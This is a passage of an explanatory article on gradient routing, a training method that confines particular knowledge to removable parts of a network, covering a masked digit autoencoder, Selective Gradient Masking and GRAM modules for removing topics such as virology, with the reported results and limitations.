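Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, who worked on the original experiment, later built the digit autoencoder with the 92.58% accuracy mentioned earlier. Its encoding has only ten numbers, one for each digit. When it trains on a 3, the mask lets the reconstruction gradient flow only through the number reserved for 3s.

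He added no L1 penalty, because this was a variational autoencoder, which has a penalty of its own. For each latent number, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The standard penalty for one number is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right),$$

which is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. For an image of a 3, the penalty pushes the other nine numbers towards pure noise, with the same one-sided push as the L1 penalty in the original design.

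The noise should also obscure any information stored in very small values, which the L1 penalty allows. The encoder could keep such values readable by reducing the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, but that would add about 4.1 to the penalty for each such number. Goldman-Wetzler didn't report a test with certificates, so nobody has checked how much information about a 3 is in the nine other numbers.

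The redrawn digits were poor. He suggested several causes, including the simple network, the small encoding and the unnatural target. The small encoding alone seems enough to explain the poor quality, since a single number can't separately describe the slant, thickness and position of a 3. He trained the model a few times before it worked well in his interactive demonstration, where users draw digits by moving ten sliders. At first, some digits corresponded to negative values, so he applied a ReLU to the encoding to make every slider run in the positive direction.

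A commenter objected that the result was close to a tautology. The training procedure needs the labels to decide where to block gradients, so finding the labels in the encoding only recovers what the designer put there. The commenter compared the method to training ten autoencoders, one per digit, and stitching them together.

Goldman-Wetzler replied that the loss had no label term and didn't reward the encoder for making the number for the correct digit the largest. He also expected the encoder to share computation between digits before the last layer, which ten separate autoencoders couldn't do. He agreed that the model had no practical use, and the commenter withdrew the comparison.

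The objection is right that we learn nothing new about handwriting from the ten numbers. The experiment tests whether a training method works, and it could have failed, because supplying labels doesn't guarantee that the network will organise itself around them. Several versions in the MNIST ablations used the same labels and masks, and some didn't split.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the MNIST split, so the evidence on splitting image encodings currently comes from Cloud and colleagues, who developed the method. They have released their code, and the network is small enough to train in minutes on a modern graphics card, so the experiment would be easy to repeat.

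### Routing words in a language model

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed the gradients from predicting the word "California" through only one of the numbers passed between its middle layers. That number also became associated with words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", and increasing it made the model write about California.

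They call this spread to related data "absorption". Routing some of the data on a topic creates useful features in the chosen region. Those features are also active on related, unrouted text, where they reduce the model's errors. Learning the same features elsewhere in the network would then reduce errors less. If this works, a designer can label only part of the data on a topic and still confine most of the topic to one region.

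A larger test aimed to remove knowledge of virology from a 0.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those units after training. The deletion increased the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at that point the damage was not limited to virology.

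A short round of retraining on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on web text. A reader commented on the announcement post that this comparison was unfair, because the web text had supplied many different examples while the virology retraining had repeated the same two. Cloud and colleagues accepted the criticism and retrained on the original mixture of data instead. This left a small increase of about 0.1 on virology, while the loss on web text returned almost to its original level.

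### Masking weights instead of activations

Some of the general damage probably came from masking activations, the values that layers pass forward. In the earlier example with four latent numbers, the mask changed the gradient reaching the previous layer from 0.45 to 0.2, so the earlier layers learned as if half of the encoding had no effect on the output. Masking the gradients of weights instead would freeze the weights that feed the third and fourth numbers but still pass the full 0.45 back to the previous layer.

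A 2025 research agenda for gradient routing recommended this change for language models. It also recommended occasionally switching off the removable part during training, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.

Shilov and colleagues use both ideas in a method they call Selective Gradient Masking. In every layer, they reserve some hidden units and a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words, for the knowledge they want to remove. Text labelled as on the unwanted topic passes through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model has to predict it alone. The remaining text, which may include unwanted material that the labels missed, trains the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

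In their first experiment, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer for Spanish, and deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. Whenever some Spanish was unlabelled, their method removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering out the labelled text did. It also did better than the 2024 version of gradient routing on both languages.

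To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, the researchers compared the model with ordinary ones trained on known amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). After the part meant to hold Spanish was removed, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

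They also looked for absorption directly by running Spanish text through a trained model without masks and measuring how strongly it would update each part. Relative to the size of the weights, the updates were much larger in the reserved part. But in the rest of the model, the updates from Spanish and English were similar in size. The size of an update doesn't show what the weights would learn from it, so this result supports absorption but doesn't explain all of the low leakage.

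In a more realistic second experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and articles on medicine or chemistry can contain biology without being labeled as biology. At any given level of general performance, the model was worse at biology after removal than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles.

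Shilov and colleagues then tried to restore the biology by fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on new data. Their model needed 92 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model, the same as with the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million with the biology-only filter. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal response to unwanted text, needed only 13 million. Their model's weaker general performance probably explains part of the difference from the biology-only filter. A filtered model that started out equally weak on general text recovered at a similar rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

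### Removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several kinds of knowledge at once. Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), the method it introduced, adds a small module to every layer for each specialised subject. General text trains the main network, sometimes with one randomly chosen module switched on. Text on a specialised subject, such as virology, passes through both the main network and that subject's module. It always updates the module but updates the main network only some of the time, at a rate the designer sets. Switching off the module after training removes most of what it contributed.

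The researchers measured performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 on one kind of text means the model predicts that text as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. In a test on children's stories, they built modules for four of 48 story topics and compared the results with those of other methods.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
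|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

LoRA trains small matrices added to a frozen model, which here was trained only on general stories. MaxEnt alters a trained model to make it uncertain about unwanted text, but fine-tuning almost completely reversed the effect. The DEMix experts have no large shared network to build on and learned too little about any of the stories, so their low scores on removed topics don't mean much.

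GRAM's results were very close to those of data filtering in every column. Filtering needs a separate training run for each combination of topics, whereas one GRAM model can switch between combinations.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject supplied about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM again matched filtering, but so did LoRA. An earlier abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reported that GRAM preserved capabilities better than LoRA, but the later paper describes the two as comparable in this setting. When the labels are complete, a designer can therefore get removable knowledge without gradient routing, by training on the general text first, freezing the result and adding each subject afterwards.

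In further tests, switching on all four GRAM modules together left performance on virology unchanged, while combining four LoRA add-ons made every subject worse. GRAM also did better when Roland and colleagues deleted half of the labels. Its average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Filtering and LoRA treat unlabelled text as general text, so the main network learns virology from it. GRAM keeps every module switched on for unlabelled text, so the virology module can learn from virology text that has no label.

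However, they removed the labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology written in unusual terms, and absorption might work less well in that case. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. On removed subjects, all three fell further behind ordinary models as size increased, although the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. The evidence is weaker at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, with only one run each. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which they attribute to its training settings. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied the method to its production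 models when the work was published in July 2026.

### The cost of keeping knowledge in one place

One reader of the 2024 work doubted that developers would accept the loss of performance, since earlier attempts at modular training had never caught on. Networks usually do better when all their parts can learn from all the data. Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that their method hurt the performance of a small language model trained on children's stories a lot, and said masking weights should do much better.

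The later results support that. Shilov and colleagues report that their method had a penalty of 5–6% of training compute on Wikipedia. In the story test, GRAM's ratio of 0.94 on general text means losing about 6% of training. Roland and colleagues also increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the data fixed. The ratio on general stories stayed near 0.88, so dividing the same data among more modules added little to the penalty.

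A reserved region also has to be large enough to hold the knowledge assigned to it. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from language models, built by training invented personal details into a known set of weights. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters failed to memorise the details reliably when only 1% or 2% of their weights were available. They succeeded with 5%, though less well than without a restriction. Broader knowledge may need a different share of the weights than these individual facts.

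The restriction may harm small models more. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a related method that confines repeated passages to designated neurons, and this method reduced general performance more in smaller models. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of that design that gives each source, such as a Wikipedia article, its own combination of neurons, so that a designer can remove one source at a time. Both methods switch neurons on and off in the forward pass, which the digit autoencoder does not do.

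### Removable knowledge and readable encodings

The language-model experiments mostly compare removal with data filtering, which is a lower standard than the certificates used for the digits. A model that never trains on a topic can still be fairly good at it. In the story test, models trained on filtered data had a compute ratio of 0.78 on topics they had never seen. The autoencoder trained only on 5–9 is a more extreme case, because 0–4 could be reconstructed from its encoding as well as 5–9 could. If the goal were only to match that autoencoder, the bottom half could pass while containing everything needed to reconstruct a 3.

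The language-model tests are harder in another respect, because Shilov and Roland and their colleagues let an attacker retrain the whole model, whereas the digit encoder stays frozen while the certificates are trained. Nobody has reported how quickly the bottom half of the encoding would learn to represent 3s if the encoder were trained on them without masks.

These experiments also don't establish whether a designer can read a module's internal values. Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module mainly affected words specific to its subject, and that turning it up gradually from zero restored the subject gradually. Both results concern the module's effect on predictions, so they don't show that its values describe virology in a form that another network or a person could interpret without the rest of the model.

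The digit autoencoder also divides its data evenly between two groups that share strokes, while the language models set aside small regions for specialised subjects and keep a large general part. Absorption helps the language models but could hinder the digit split. Suppose the bottom half learns a curve from 8s that is also useful for 3s. The decoder receives both halves, so that curve reduces the error on 3s and gives the top half a weaker training signal to learn its own. This sharing would help with a removable virology module because it draws related knowledge into the part that the designer plans to delete. In the autoencoder, it would keep information about 3s in the wrong half, and the L1 penalty has to counteract this.
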